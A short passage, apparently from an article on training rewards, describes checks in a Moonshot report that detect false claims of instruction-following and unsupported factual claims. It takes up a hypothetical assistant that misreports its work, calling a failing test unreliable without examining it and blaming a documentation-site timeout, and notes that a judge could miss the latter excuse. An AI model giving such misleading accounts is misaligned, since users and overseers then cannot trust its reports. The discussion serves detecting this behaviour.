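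Two other checks in the same report come closer to rewarding only verified claims. One looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. The other is a judge trained to find factual claims that have no supporting evidence in the material available to the model, and Moonshot used its verdicts as a reward. If the assistant had never examined the failing test, such a judge should flag the claim that the test is unreliable. It would be more likely to miss the excuse about the documentation site, because the log does contain a timeout, even though a second request had returned the correct function names.
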